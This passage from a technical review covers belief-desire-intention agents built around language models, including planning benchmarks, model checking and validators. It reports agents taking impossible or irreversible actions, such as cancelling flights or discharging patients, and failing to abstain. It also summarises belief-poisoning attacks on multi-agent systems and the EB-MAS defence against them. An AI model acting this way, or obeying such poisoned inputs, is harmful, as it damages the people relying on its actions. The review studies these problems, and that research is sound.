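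These edits targeted the choice of move rather than the decoded belief about the state, so they don't test control by beliefs either. They may also have been made in the wrong place. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two other models that had to decide whether to call a tool. They could predict the decision from activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. They left gpt-oss-20b out of the editing tests because its architecture requires a different technique. This requirement may help explain the weak results in the grid.

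Their examples also show how a model's reasoning can adapt to a decision it didn't produce. A user asks a model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. The unedited model explains that it can't play music. With edited activations, the same model reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Someone who read only the second answer would see reasons leading to the action, but no mention of the edit that caused it.

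### Why behavior does not settle what a model believes

Identifying a gap between a model's beliefs and its actions requires knowing the model's goals, which is a general difficulty in attributing beliefs to language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two often allow a good guess at the third. If a dog wants food and goes to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. This inference works because people know roughly what dogs want. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so the same action fits many combinations of them.

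In one grid, Arghal and colleagues left the key in place but removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Two different accounts would predict this detour. The model may have wanted only to reach the goal and believed that it would need the key, or it may have understood the grid perfectly and been attracted to keys, which usually mean progress in games.

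The earlier example with two states shows how this affects R. The agent gave the states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and went right, which produced a gap of 0.4. Suppose success on the right is worth 3 to the agent instead of 1. Going right is then worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average and going left is still worth 0.7, so going right is the best choice and R is 0. The gap also disappears if the original values hold but the agent's real probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Anyone who sees only the move cannot tell an inconsistent agent from a consistent one with different values or beliefs.

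More observations don't necessarily help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that preferences cannot be inferred from behavior without assumptions about how the agent plans. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in economics and machine learning, where many reward functions can explain one set of choices. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people maximize their expected reward.

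Okcu and colleagues infer the model's values by making a similar assumption, that it tends to choose moves it values. This fits awkwardly with their question, because they then use the inferred values to measure how far the model's moves depart from what it values. The fitting also treats the model as if it knew the true state, while the formula for R treats it as uncertain. They acknowledge that the result is an inferred structure of preferences and not the model's true values.

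With people, researchers can get around the problem by offering bets, since nearly everybody wants the money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that a language model can't receive the winnings and may not care about them, so the paper recommends looking for beliefs inside the network. The probes in the grid experiment do this, which helps with the belief, but calculating R still requires the values.

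### Consequences for hybrids

The grid-world agent has no belief base, plan library or interpreter, so it is not a BDI hybrid. All the main results come from one small model on one grid layout. They are most relevant to systems where the model itself writes the beliefs and intentions, such as the investor in MemeEconomy, and to plans that leave a decision to a model call.

In such systems, a stored intention can influence the model's choice, as the added sentence did, if the program puts it into the prompt before the model chooses. A mistaken intention could have just as much influence. If the program copies an intention from the end of the model's reply, it may be recording a choice the model made much earlier. Deleting that record would not undo the choice, whereas a Jason agent that drops an intention stops carrying out the plan.

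Another option is to take the final choice away from the model. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,200 generated situations, each with four ordered rules and an instruction to apply the first whose condition held. Jason chooses among applicable plans in much the same way. JEV, a commercial model that picks from a list of options without writing reasoning, chose the right action 79.1% of the time. When Li and colleagues used only JEV's answers to factual questions and had ordinary code apply the rules, the score rose to 99.6%.

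The method needs prewritten rules. On ALFWorld, a simulated household without such rules, giving JEV the relevant facts improved its choices by only 5.3 percentage points. Giving it the next subgoal, such as taking an object to the sink, improved them by 16.3 points, but JEV identified the right subgoal by itself in only 66.8% of cases. In an AgentSpeak program, the plan bodies supply the subgoals.

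## A planning benchmark that checks every action

In the grid world, a short program could calculate which moves were good. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, do the same for longer tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and finding beds for hospital patients. A language model reads each task in ordinary English, and a formal model hidden from it checks whether each action is possible, whether the actions reach the goal and whether any plan could.

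The benchmark checks every action because a final success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded or failed. An agent can reach the right result after an illegal step, and one that fails may have broken a single rule or never come near the goal.

### Switching off a busy server

One task has two servers, `s1_eu` and `s2_eu`, and three batches of traffic called buckets. Each server handles one bucket, and the third is unassigned. The goal is to have all three buckets on `s1_eu` and `s2_eu` switched off. The English description includes the rules, for example that a server must be idle before anyone can switch it off.

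The hidden version is in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard input language for classical planners. It lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Together these define a function γ that gives the next state, and γ is undefined where an action is impossible. A plan a₁, …, a_T that starts in state s₀ passes through the states

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The plan is executable if γ is defined at every step, and valid if the last state also meets the goal. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan. The shortest valid plan here has four actions: unassign bucket `b2` from `s2_eu`, assign it to `s1_eu`, assign `b3` to `s1_eu`, and power off `s2_eu`.

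In offline planning, the model receives the whole description and returns either a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE. The existing program VAL then validates the plan. In online acting, the model works through tools, one call at a time. Some calls only retrieve information, such as the list of actions or the current state. Others change the state. The model ends the episode with a final call claiming that the agent has reached the goal or that the task is impossible.

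Planning researchers call actions that gather information "epistemic" and actions that change the world "ontic". *Before Agents Decide* (2026) illustrates a similar distinction with a Rubik's Cube. Turning the whole cube to see a hidden side doesn't bring it closer to being solved, but it makes the next move easier to judge.

In an example from the paper's supplement, an agent immediately tries to power off `s2_eu`. The action requires a load of 0, but the server still has a load of 1, so the episode ends as a failure. A request to assign a nonexistent bucket, `b4`, only returns an error message, and the agent may continue. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the episode after an impossible action because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in a real deployment.

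### Why acting online need not be harder

An online agent can always imitate an offline planner:

1. It calls four tools to get the task overview, the objects, the actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline description.
2. It works out a complete plan without touching the environment.
3. It executes the plan one action at a time.
4. It submits the result.

A plan of length L takes L + 5 calls this way. The limit for a solvable task is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater, so the four-action server plan would use nine of 20. The agent could look at the state before every action and still finish within the limit. Only the agent's actions change the world, so a plan that is valid at the start stays valid. The environment therefore can't explain why an online agent would do worse than an offline planner with the same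 model.

The proof is about what an online agent could do. The tested agents were told to propose one action at a time, and were allowed but not asked to plan ahead. A shortfall may therefore come from the software around the model as much as from the model.

### 1,800 episodes

The benchmark has five domains with ten tasks each, eight solvable and two not. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have between two and 63 actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four models with six offline prompting strategies and three online designs, once on every task:

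4 × (6 + 3) × 50 = 1,800 episodes.

The basic online design is ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then makes one tool call. Reflexion adds short lessons after malformed calls, and Critic has the same model review each proposed action. Neither beat ReAct for any model. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Offline, direct prompt | Offline, best strategy | Online, ReAct |
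|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

The drop from 77.5% to 40% is somewhat inflated because it compares the best of six strategies with the best of three designs. Between the two plain versions, GPT-4o fell from 57.5% to 40%. Still, all four models did worse online, and the pooled results were lower in every domain.

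GPT-4o's best offline score came from a prompt to think step by step. With this prompt, it solved nine tasks that it had failed with the direct prompt and failed one that it had solved. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, and with 20 comparisons, one or two may well look this good by chance. None of the gains from prompting is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, a strategy that generates and scores several continuations of a plan, used about 22 times as many tokens as the direct prompt and did worse with three of the four models.

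Impossible actions were the immediate cause of most failures. They appeared in 89% of the failed offline plans for solvable tasks and ended 84% of the failed online episodes. Tasks that needed longer plans were not necessarily harder. The package deliveries needed up to 63 actions and the block towers at most 14, but offline success was 30.2% on both.

### Bold agents

The online agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never looked at it, although their instructions advised them to look when unsure.

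Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare them to the "bold" agents of Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. A bold BDI agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders. A cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity, which takes time but lets it react when the world changes. Neither is always better, because reconsidering wastes effort if the world stays still and the plan is good.

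The benchmark's world doesn't change on its own, so an agent that looked once and kept perfect track of its own actions would never need to look again. A figure of 7.3% is therefore not bad in itself. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the general point that a check has no value if it can't change what the agent does. In the one complete episode in the supplement, GPT-4o looked at the servers once, executed all four actions and succeeded.

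Boldness also can't explain why online agents did worse than offline planners, which never observe the environment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the online agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by making the agents write a full plan first. This explanation also weakens the comparison with bold BDI agents, because those agents have a plan to which they are committed.

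They also write that looking at the state would have exposed most of the impossible actions. The model would still have had to use what it saw, however, and the grid-world model sometimes walked into a wall that it had correctly reported. In the Critic design, the reviewer read the same history as the acting model and could not query the state. Impossible actions ended 66% of Critic episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct. Another 15% of Critic episodes ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one up.

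### Goals that cannot be achieved

The systems recognized an impossible task in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. A person can easily see that some of these tasks are impossible. In one, a delivery has to reach a city that has no truck, and in another, the blocks have to form a tower that loops back on itself. Thirteen of the 22 offline successes came from one task in which a robot has no usable gripper. The systems called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes.

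The offline prompt may have contributed to this. It included instructions for declaring a task unsolvable, but it also contained the line "If you are unsure, make the safest progress", which favors submitting some plan over none. The online instructions had no such line, and agents in the online setting did no better.

BDI theory has a rule for when an agent may drop a goal, and Cohen and Levesque use it to define commitment in *Intention is choice with commitment*. A 1994 summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives two conditions: the agent believes that it has achieved the goal, or believes that it never will. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the tested systems almost never do what a rational agent would. But the rule depends on what the agent believes, which the benchmark does not measure. A model that carries on because it wrongly believes a truck is available is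 mistaken about the world but still follows the rule.

BDI programs don't follow the rule automatically either. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe a thirsty agent that goes to buy a can of soda and finds it sold out, though the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, because the language allows it to drop a whole intention when the next step is blocked. An agent in an earlier language, CAN, may wait indefinitely for more soda. In their own language, the agent switches to water. A programmer can also attach a failure condition to a goal, so that the agent drops the goal once it believes the condition holds, but the programmer has to think of the condition in advance.

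### Results from newer models

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. The percentages therefore don't describe the models of late 2026. They are also imprecise, because there were only 50 tasks and one run of each configuration. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's best offline score runs from 65% to 90%.

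Reasoning models do much better on self-contained puzzles. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest plan for difficult block-stacking problems. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3 identified every impossible block-stacking task but solved only 60% to 80% of the possible ones. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 without reasoning claimed to find a path through 25 of 28 mazes that had none. With a medium amount of reasoning, it made that claim for six of them.

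Tasks with software tools remain harder. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary tool from each of 1,036 tasks and instructed models to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. The best single model, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 57.8% working alone, but in only 2.6% when it wrote a plan for a second model to execute. The 2.6% covers only infeasible tasks, so a planner that refused too readily would also score well. The 23.5% may be unreliable too, because Cheng and colleagues list 223 infeasible tasks as completed correctly by GPT-5.5, exactly the number on which it continued, and may have confused the two counts.

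To guard against excessive refusal, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single change that makes acting wrong. The change may make the task impossible, ambiguous or risky. An agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly. GPT-4o did so for 33.0% of the pairs, and the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 59.5%. When the reason to stop emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown that reason to the model, so gathering more information would not have helped in those cases.

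### What a context test or a validator would catch

None of the tested agents had a BDI interpreter. An AgentSpeak programmer could write the shutdown as two plans, shown here in simplified form:

```
+!shut(S) : load(S, 0) <- power_off(S).

+!shut(S) : on(B, S) & room(T) & T \== S <-
    unassign(B, S); assign(B, T); !shut(S).
```

While the agent believes that `s2_eu` has a load of 1, only the second plan applies. It moves the bucket to a server with room and posts the goal again. By then the load is 0, so the first plan applies.

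These contexts would prevent the fatal action in the supplement. They would also stop the agent if no other server had room, because neither plan would apply and the goal would fail. But the goal would fail in the same way if the agent could have switched on a third server and nobody had written a plan for that, so the interpreter can't distinguish a missing plan from an impossible goal.

The agent can still take the fatal action if its belief base wrongly contains `load(s2_eu, 0)`, or if the plan's author, whether a person or a model as in JaKtA, omits the condition.

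An external validator checks the proposed action against the formal model and the actual state, so it would catch both mistakes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator between the model and the environment to block impossible actions and return an error. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks. A validator would let the agent try again in each of those episodes, but it is uncertain whether the agent would use that chance well. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Goebel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) let a model see the state after every action and start over when a plan went wrong. It solved 66.7% of the block-stacking tasks, only slightly more than the 63.7% it solved by writing the whole plan at once. A classical planner solved 85.3%.

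A validator that checks actions one at a time also permits anything the rules allow. In the hospital domain, the rules allow an agent to discharge any patient who is in a bed. An agent that needs a free bed could discharge someone who should have stayed, and the rules provide no way to readmit that patient. Liu and colleagues observed a similar error in seven models, which canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

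Such a validator also cannot detect an impossible task. If the robot has no usable gripper, the validator blocks every attempt to pick up a ball, and the agent can keep trying until its calls run out. To establish that no plan exists, a program has to search the possible states, as a planner does. That search would also show that discharging the patient makes the goal unreachable, and on solvable tasks it would usually find the plan.

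All of this requires a formal model of the task. Without one, developers can have the agent gather evidence before it acts. The system in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) drafts an action, lists specific ways it could be wrong and looks for evidence before executing it. This check again depends on a language model, which may overlook an important problem.

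A language model can also write the formal description and leave the search to a planner. *SokoBench* (2026) tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with rules that experts had checked. The planner made no illegal moves, but GPT-5-mini sometimes gave it a well-formed description of a different puzzle.

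## What can be verified when a language model is part of the agent

A validator checks one proposed action against the current state, just before the agent executes it. A program model checker runs before the agent is deployed, executing the program along every possible path and searching for a run that breaks a stated rule. A language model complicates this because nobody can list in advance everything it might write, but part of the method still works.

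### Checking every run

*A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes AJPF, a checker for BDI programs. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which runs ordinary Java programs on its own virtual machine and records every point where a run could have gone another way. When a run ends, the tool returns to one of these points and takes another branch, until it has tried them all. If it finds a violation, it lists the steps that led there. The program must have a finite number of possible states, or the search might never end.

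AJPF adds terms for mental states, so a rule may contain "the agent believes that". It evaluates this phrase by checking the agent's own data, and it checks only after each complete reasoning cycle to limit the number of states.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, describe an earlier system for a restricted form of AgentSpeak, in which an agent believes a statement exactly when the statement is in its belief base. Their example has two robots on a five-by-five grid. The first, `r1`, looks for garbage and carries each piece to the second, `r2`, which burns it. The first robot's arm may fail up to twice before it picks up a piece. Bordini and colleagues expected this rule to hold:

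□(Bel r1 garbage(r1) → ◊ garbage(r2))

The box means "always" and the diamond "eventually". The rule says that whenever `r1` believes there is garbage where it stands, there should at some later point be garbage where `r2` stands. The checker found a run that breaks this rule. `r1` delivers the last piece, and `r2` burns it before `r1` updates its beliefs. For a moment `r1` still believes the garbage is there, but no more will ever reach `r2`. The other five rules passed.

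Such a search can be slow. For one of the rules that passed, the Spin checker went through 333,413 states in 66 seconds. Java PathFinder went through fewer states but took almost 19 hours, on the computers of the time and with a preliminary version of the translation.

### A rover that gets warnings from a language model

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a BDI agent for a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. The rover takes readings at waypoints, keeps its distance from the drums and avoids high radiation if it can. They chose a BDI agent partly because developers can verify its decisions. They give the example of agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen, which can be verified with AJPF. AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, and does so in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent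 down. Their design limits machine learning to narrow jobs such as classifying images.

Suppose that somebody extends the rover with a language model that reads the workers' notes. If the model judges from a note that an area is dangerous, the program adds a belief such as `unsafe(b)`. In AgentSpeak notation, the plans might be:

```
+!inspect(A) : unsafe(A) <- report(A).

+!inspect(A) : not unsafe(A) <-
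    approach(A); enter(A); measure(A).
```

The rule to check is that the rover never enters an area it believes to be unsafe:

□(Bel rover unsafe(b) → ¬Does rover enter(b))

`Does` means that the action is the next one to be carried out. The checker can't run the language model on every possible note, so the programmer replaces the model with an arbitrary choice. At the start of each cycle, `unsafe(b)` may be present or absent, and the checker tries both. It soon finds this run:

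1. In the first cycle, `unsafe(b)` is absent. The interpreter selects the second plan, and the rover approaches area b.
2. In the second cycle, the model reads a new note and the program adds `unsafe(b)`. The interpreter doesn't check the context of a running plan again, so the next step is `enter(b)`.

The rover goes into an area that it believes to be unsafe. Both plans look sensible, and a programmer who tested the rover with a fixed set of notes could easily miss the problem. One repair is to make entering a separate goal, so that the interpreter has to check the belief again:

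```
+!inspect(A) : not unsafe(A) <- approach(A); !go_in(A).

+!go_in(A) : not unsafe(A) <- enter(A); measure(A).

+!go_in(A) : unsafe(A) <- report(A).
```

If the rover has only one intention and completes each action before the next cycle, the interpreter now checks the belief and executes `enter` in the same cycle, so the rule holds in every run. If the rover had a second intention, the interpreter could switch to it after selecting the plan but before the rover enters the area, and the checker would report that run too.

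The proof covers any language model, including future ones, because it depends only on the form of the model's answers. The program has to reduce the model's free text to a fixed list of possible beliefs and reject everything else, since otherwise the number of states would be infinite. Even with a fixed list, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten areas that may each be safe or unsafe give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of beliefs, and 20 areas give over a million.

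The proof does not show whether area b is dangerous. If the model misreads a note about a leaking drum and reports nothing, the rover enters, and the rule still holds because the rover did not believe that the area was unsafe. The rule would hold even if the model never reported any danger.

The programmer could instead write a rule that the rover never enters an area where the actual radiation level is high. The checker would immediately find a counterexample, a run in which the level is high and the model does not report it. To prove this rule, the programmer would have to assume that the model reports every dangerous area. Checking the agent program cannot establish that assumption, so the model has to be tested on real notes to measure its error rate. If the model missed 2% of dangerous areas, the rover would drive into 2% of the dangerous areas on its route, even though its program had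 been verified.

Bordini and colleagues could catch a false belief about garbage because their checker included a simulation of the grid that determined both what `r1` perceived and what was true. There is no comparable simulation of how a language model interprets a note.

Treating the answers as arbitrary also makes it impossible to prove that the rover will complete any task. The property "the rover eventually measures area b" fails, because the model might classify the area as unsafe every time. An agent such as NatBDI would be even harder to verify, because a classifier determines whether each plan's context holds. The checker would have to treat those decisions as arbitrary too, and could then prove little about which plan the agent uses.

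### Plans that arrive after the proof

In the system of Bordini and colleagues, the translator turns every plan in the library into a piece of the program that the checker explores. A proof about that program is therefore a proof about that set of plans. Suppose that the rover later gets the goal of fetching a sample and, like a JaKtA agent, has a language model write the missing plan:

```
+!fetch_sample(A) : true <- enter(A); collect(A).
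```

The plan has no condition about safety. The old proof is still correct, but only for the old program, which the rover no longer runs.

Checking the new program from the beginning gives the strongest guarantee, but the rover would have to wait for the result, and the wait grows with the number of states. A small program may take seconds to check, but checking just two simple robots with an unsuitable tool took 19 hours.

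The programmer can avoid the wait by restricting what a generated plan may contain. A generated plan that must post `!go_in(A)` instead of using `enter` has to go through the plans that test for danger. The checker can cover this case in advance by treating the generated plan as arbitrary too, meaning any series of permitted steps in any order. The restrictions must also stop a generated plan from deleting the belief `unsafe(b)` or bringing its own version of `go_in`. JaKtA currently lets a new plan replace an old one with the same trigger and context. Under these restrictions, the agent can't use a plan that needs a forbidden step, even when the plan is safe.

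Finally, a person can approve each plan before the agent uses it. Anybody who knows the rule would probably notice the missing condition in `fetch_sample`. Problems that depend on timing are much harder to spot by reading. For example, Bordini and colleagues wrote their robots' plans by hand and at first gave one plan an empty context. This made the robot behave inconsistently when it passed garbage on its way to deliver another piece.

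Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a feature that would help the reviewer. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, and the program would test the instruction without moving the rover and report the obstacle, for instance that the waypoint is too close to a drum. This would also work for new plans, but each question covers only one situation, and they have not yet built the system.

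### Ways of obtaining checked plans

Another approach is to generate plans with a method that checks them as it goes. Léveillé's tool ATLantis starts from a goal in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express that a group of agents has a strategy for achieving something whatever other agents do. In the demonstration, two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns must meet at a treasure and dig at the same moment, and each may dig only once. Neither initially knows both agents' positions.

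ATLantis writes a separate plan for every state of knowledge that an agent could be in. The agent may consider any non-empty set of rows possible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases, and any non-empty set of columns, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7. The same goes for the other agent's position, so the number of plans is

15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025.

The tool generated them in under five minutes, and the agents found the treasure. On a ten-by-ten grid, the same calculation gives about a trillion plans.

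The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because Léveillé counts a goal as achievable even if the right action differs between two situations the agent can't tell apart. A plan may therefore be right for only one of them. If the tool finds no strategy for a state of knowledge, it searches for one that works under a more specific guess about the unknown values. In the demonstration, the agents select a new plan after each observation, which lets them recover from a poor choice. One agent spends a turn trying to move off the edge of the grid, which is allowed because the goal only has to be reached eventually. The method also requires a correct handwritten model of the world, in which every action has a predictable result.

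*Generalised BDI Planning* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren, 2025) avoids the explosion in the number of plans with GePetto, an agent that has no plan library. A planner writes a short program with loops and conditions that solves a family of problems, such as packing any number of parcels. The agent uses this program to work out the steps for each goal. After carrying out the steps, it checks whether its beliefs satisfy the goal rather than assuming that running the plan achieved it. The agent drops an intention if the program no longer offers a way to achieve it.

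In a simulated warehouse with up to 25 goals, GePetto called its planner once, while a version with a conventional planner called it once for each goal and spent much more time planning. In a simulated factory where machines broke down at random, having GePetto's planner write a program from scratch took far longer than making conventional plans one at a time. GePetto was faster there only because Meneguzzi and colleagues had the planner prepare a partial program in advance. The method relies on a correct description of what every action requires and does. If the description omits that a machine overheats, a valid plan can still ruin the machine.

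Neither method involves a language model, and both need a formal description of the task, which takes an expert to write. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model write the description. It received a plan in English, along with the rules and the goal, and translated all of this into a set of states and transitions. It also wrote the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, usually of the form "eventually, the goal holds". A model checker then determined whether the plan met the formula. For comparison, the language model also judged the same plans directly, without any logic:

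| Model | Method | No usable result | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | translation and checker | 6.87% | 95.89% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgment | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o | translation and checker | 34.61% | 52.06% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgment | 0% | 80.37% | 79.95% |

F1 combines precision P, the share of plans labeled valid that really were valid, with recall R, the share of valid plans that the method labeled valid:

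F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5 with the checker achieved 99.44% precision and 93.34% recall. The plans came from a simplified version of the PlanBench benchmark, where the only task was to judge whether a plan was valid.

The accuracy and F1 figures exclude plans for which the translation produced no usable result. If these plans count as failures, GPT-5 with the checker judged about 89% of all plans correctly (0.9313 × 0.9589). The direct method judged more than 99% correctly in about a third of the time, so adding formal verification made the answers less accurate on this test.

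The checker proves only that the translated plan satisfies the translated goal. Ramani and colleagues found cases where a translation by GPT-5 passed the check but did not fully reflect what the plan was meant to do. Suppose the English plan is to enter area b if the reading is low, and the translation drops the condition. The checker may correctly prove that this different plan reaches the goal. Because one model translates both the plan and the goal into logic, a single misunderstanding can also distort both in the same way, and the check will still pass.

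A person can read the translated states and formula, correct them and run the check again, which a direct judgment of "valid" doesn't allow. But someone has to compare the logic with the English, and this takes the expertise that the method was supposed to replace. ChatBDI has much the same problem, because a well-formed belief could still differ from what the speaker meant.

### A forensics agent that can decline to answer

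An agent can take the reliability of a model's answer into account even when nobody can prove that the answer is true. Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics*, built a Jason agent that does this. It helps investigators work out from a building's sensors whether a room was occupied, and by how many people. Its learned component is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, rather than a language model.

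The random forest supplies an estimate and a confidence score. The agent stores the confidence and the state of the sensors as beliefs, and uses them to choose a plan. It accepts the estimate if the confidence is high, and if it is low, either applies handwritten rules that work from the remaining sensors or abstains. It logs these beliefs, the plan it used and the time, so that an investigator can later defend or challenge the conclusion.

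Deconto and colleagues trained the forest on 80% of their data and corrupted the rest by deleting single readings at random and switching off sensors for periods. Over ten runs, the agent intervened 2,156 times and was right in 1,636 cases (76%). The forest made 1,005 errors.

In most runs, the agent made more "corrections" than the forest made errors, which Deconto and colleagues take as a sign of strength. But an agent can't correct more errors than there are, so the forest must already have been right in at least 631 of the 1,636 "corrections". One column of their results is supposed to give the difference between the two numbers, but it doesn't. For the first run, the difference is 66 (199 − 133), and the column contains 101. The column may instead count the forest's errors that the agent corrected, in which case the agent corrected 693 of the 1,005 errors, about 69%.

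Deconto and colleagues do not report how often the BDI agent abstained, how often it replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one, or how accurate the whole system was with and without the agent. Their results are preliminary and don't yet establish how much the agent adds.

A model checker could prove that this agent never accepts an estimate with low confidence, but that proof would not show that high confidence deserves trust. The belief that the confidence is 0.9 is true as long as the forest output 0.9, but the estimate is right nine times out of ten only if the scores are well calibrated, and broken sensors can upset the calibration. The agent will accept a wrong estimate if its confidence is high. With a language model, it is also difficult to obtain a meaningful score, since a confidence that the model writes down is itself generated text.

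### Proposing a belief and adopting it

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) generalizes this division of labor. Generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules in the surrounding program determine whether to adopt them and when to revise or drop them. For example, a candidate goal might become an intention only after a feasibility check or a person's approval.

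Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of vehicles. When one overheats, a language model suggests a cause and a series of steps. The program checks the form of each step and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, the program may reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible. If any check fails, it takes no action and alerts a person. Nowaczyk argues for this design but reports no experiment. Developers would have to write and maintain all the rules, and each additional check can delay or block a good proposal.

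Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a version of this idea for beliefs. In their system, EB-MAS, a language model reads an incoming message and proposes a change to a stored belief, along with the evidence for it. The program traces the evidence to its origin, so that three agents repeating one report count as one source. It then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. The largest change it permits is

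B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r),

where Q measures the quality of the evidence, u the uncertainty about the claim and r the pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority. The constant η sets the scale. Suppose a message urges the rover to treat area b as safe, and would raise the strength of that belief from 0.3 to 0.9. With η = 1, Q = 0.5, u = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.2, so the strength rises only to 0.5. One consequence is odd. The more uncertain the agent is, the less it may change its mind, although an uncertain belief is usually the one that new evidence should move most.

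The most demanding test ran over four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Some attacks repeated a claim from a single source, and others shifted a belief in small steps:

| Defense | False or unsupported updates stored | Good updates wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of trusted sources | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Classifier trained on source data | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
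| EB-MAS without source tracing and history | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

EB-MAS's success in this test depended on the two components that trace shared sources and keep a history of changes, not on scoring each piece of evidence separately. Without them, it did no better than no defense at all. The test design partly explains this, since Li and colleagues made the attacks and the good updates look alike in number of sources, support and stated reliability. They also used the kinds of attack that the two components are meant to catch. In a simpler test with 400 attacks, a plain list of trusted tools stopped every one, as did EB-MAS.

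A test on deceptive requests with images shows more clearly the trade-off between preventing unsafe responses and blocking harmless cases. An automatic judge rated 68% of responses unsafe when no defense was used. EB-MAS reduced this to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A stricter threshold reduced unsafe responses to 1.8% but blocked almost 19% of harmless cases.

Li and colleagues have not yet measured how much time the checks take or how well the system handles forged records of origin. EB-MAS also does not establish that a source is truthful. If a trusted worker writes down the wrong area, the rover will store a false belief with a valid record of origin.

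*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard vocabulary for recording the history of a mental state: when it arose, what triggered it, which process produced it and what justifies it. In Jason, a source tag identifies only the sender of a belief. With the new vocabulary, a developer could also look up which beliefs led to a desire, or what an agent believed at a particular time.

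Zuppiroli and colleagues tried the vocabulary with GPT-4o on 13 cases, nine of which involved finding contradictions. Adding it to the prompt helped in two of the nine and made no difference in the others. In one case, the model flagged checking into a hotel from home as a contradiction both with and without the vocabulary. With the vocabulary, it also flagged buying water filters at work, which is debatable because people can order filters from their desks. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the prompt.

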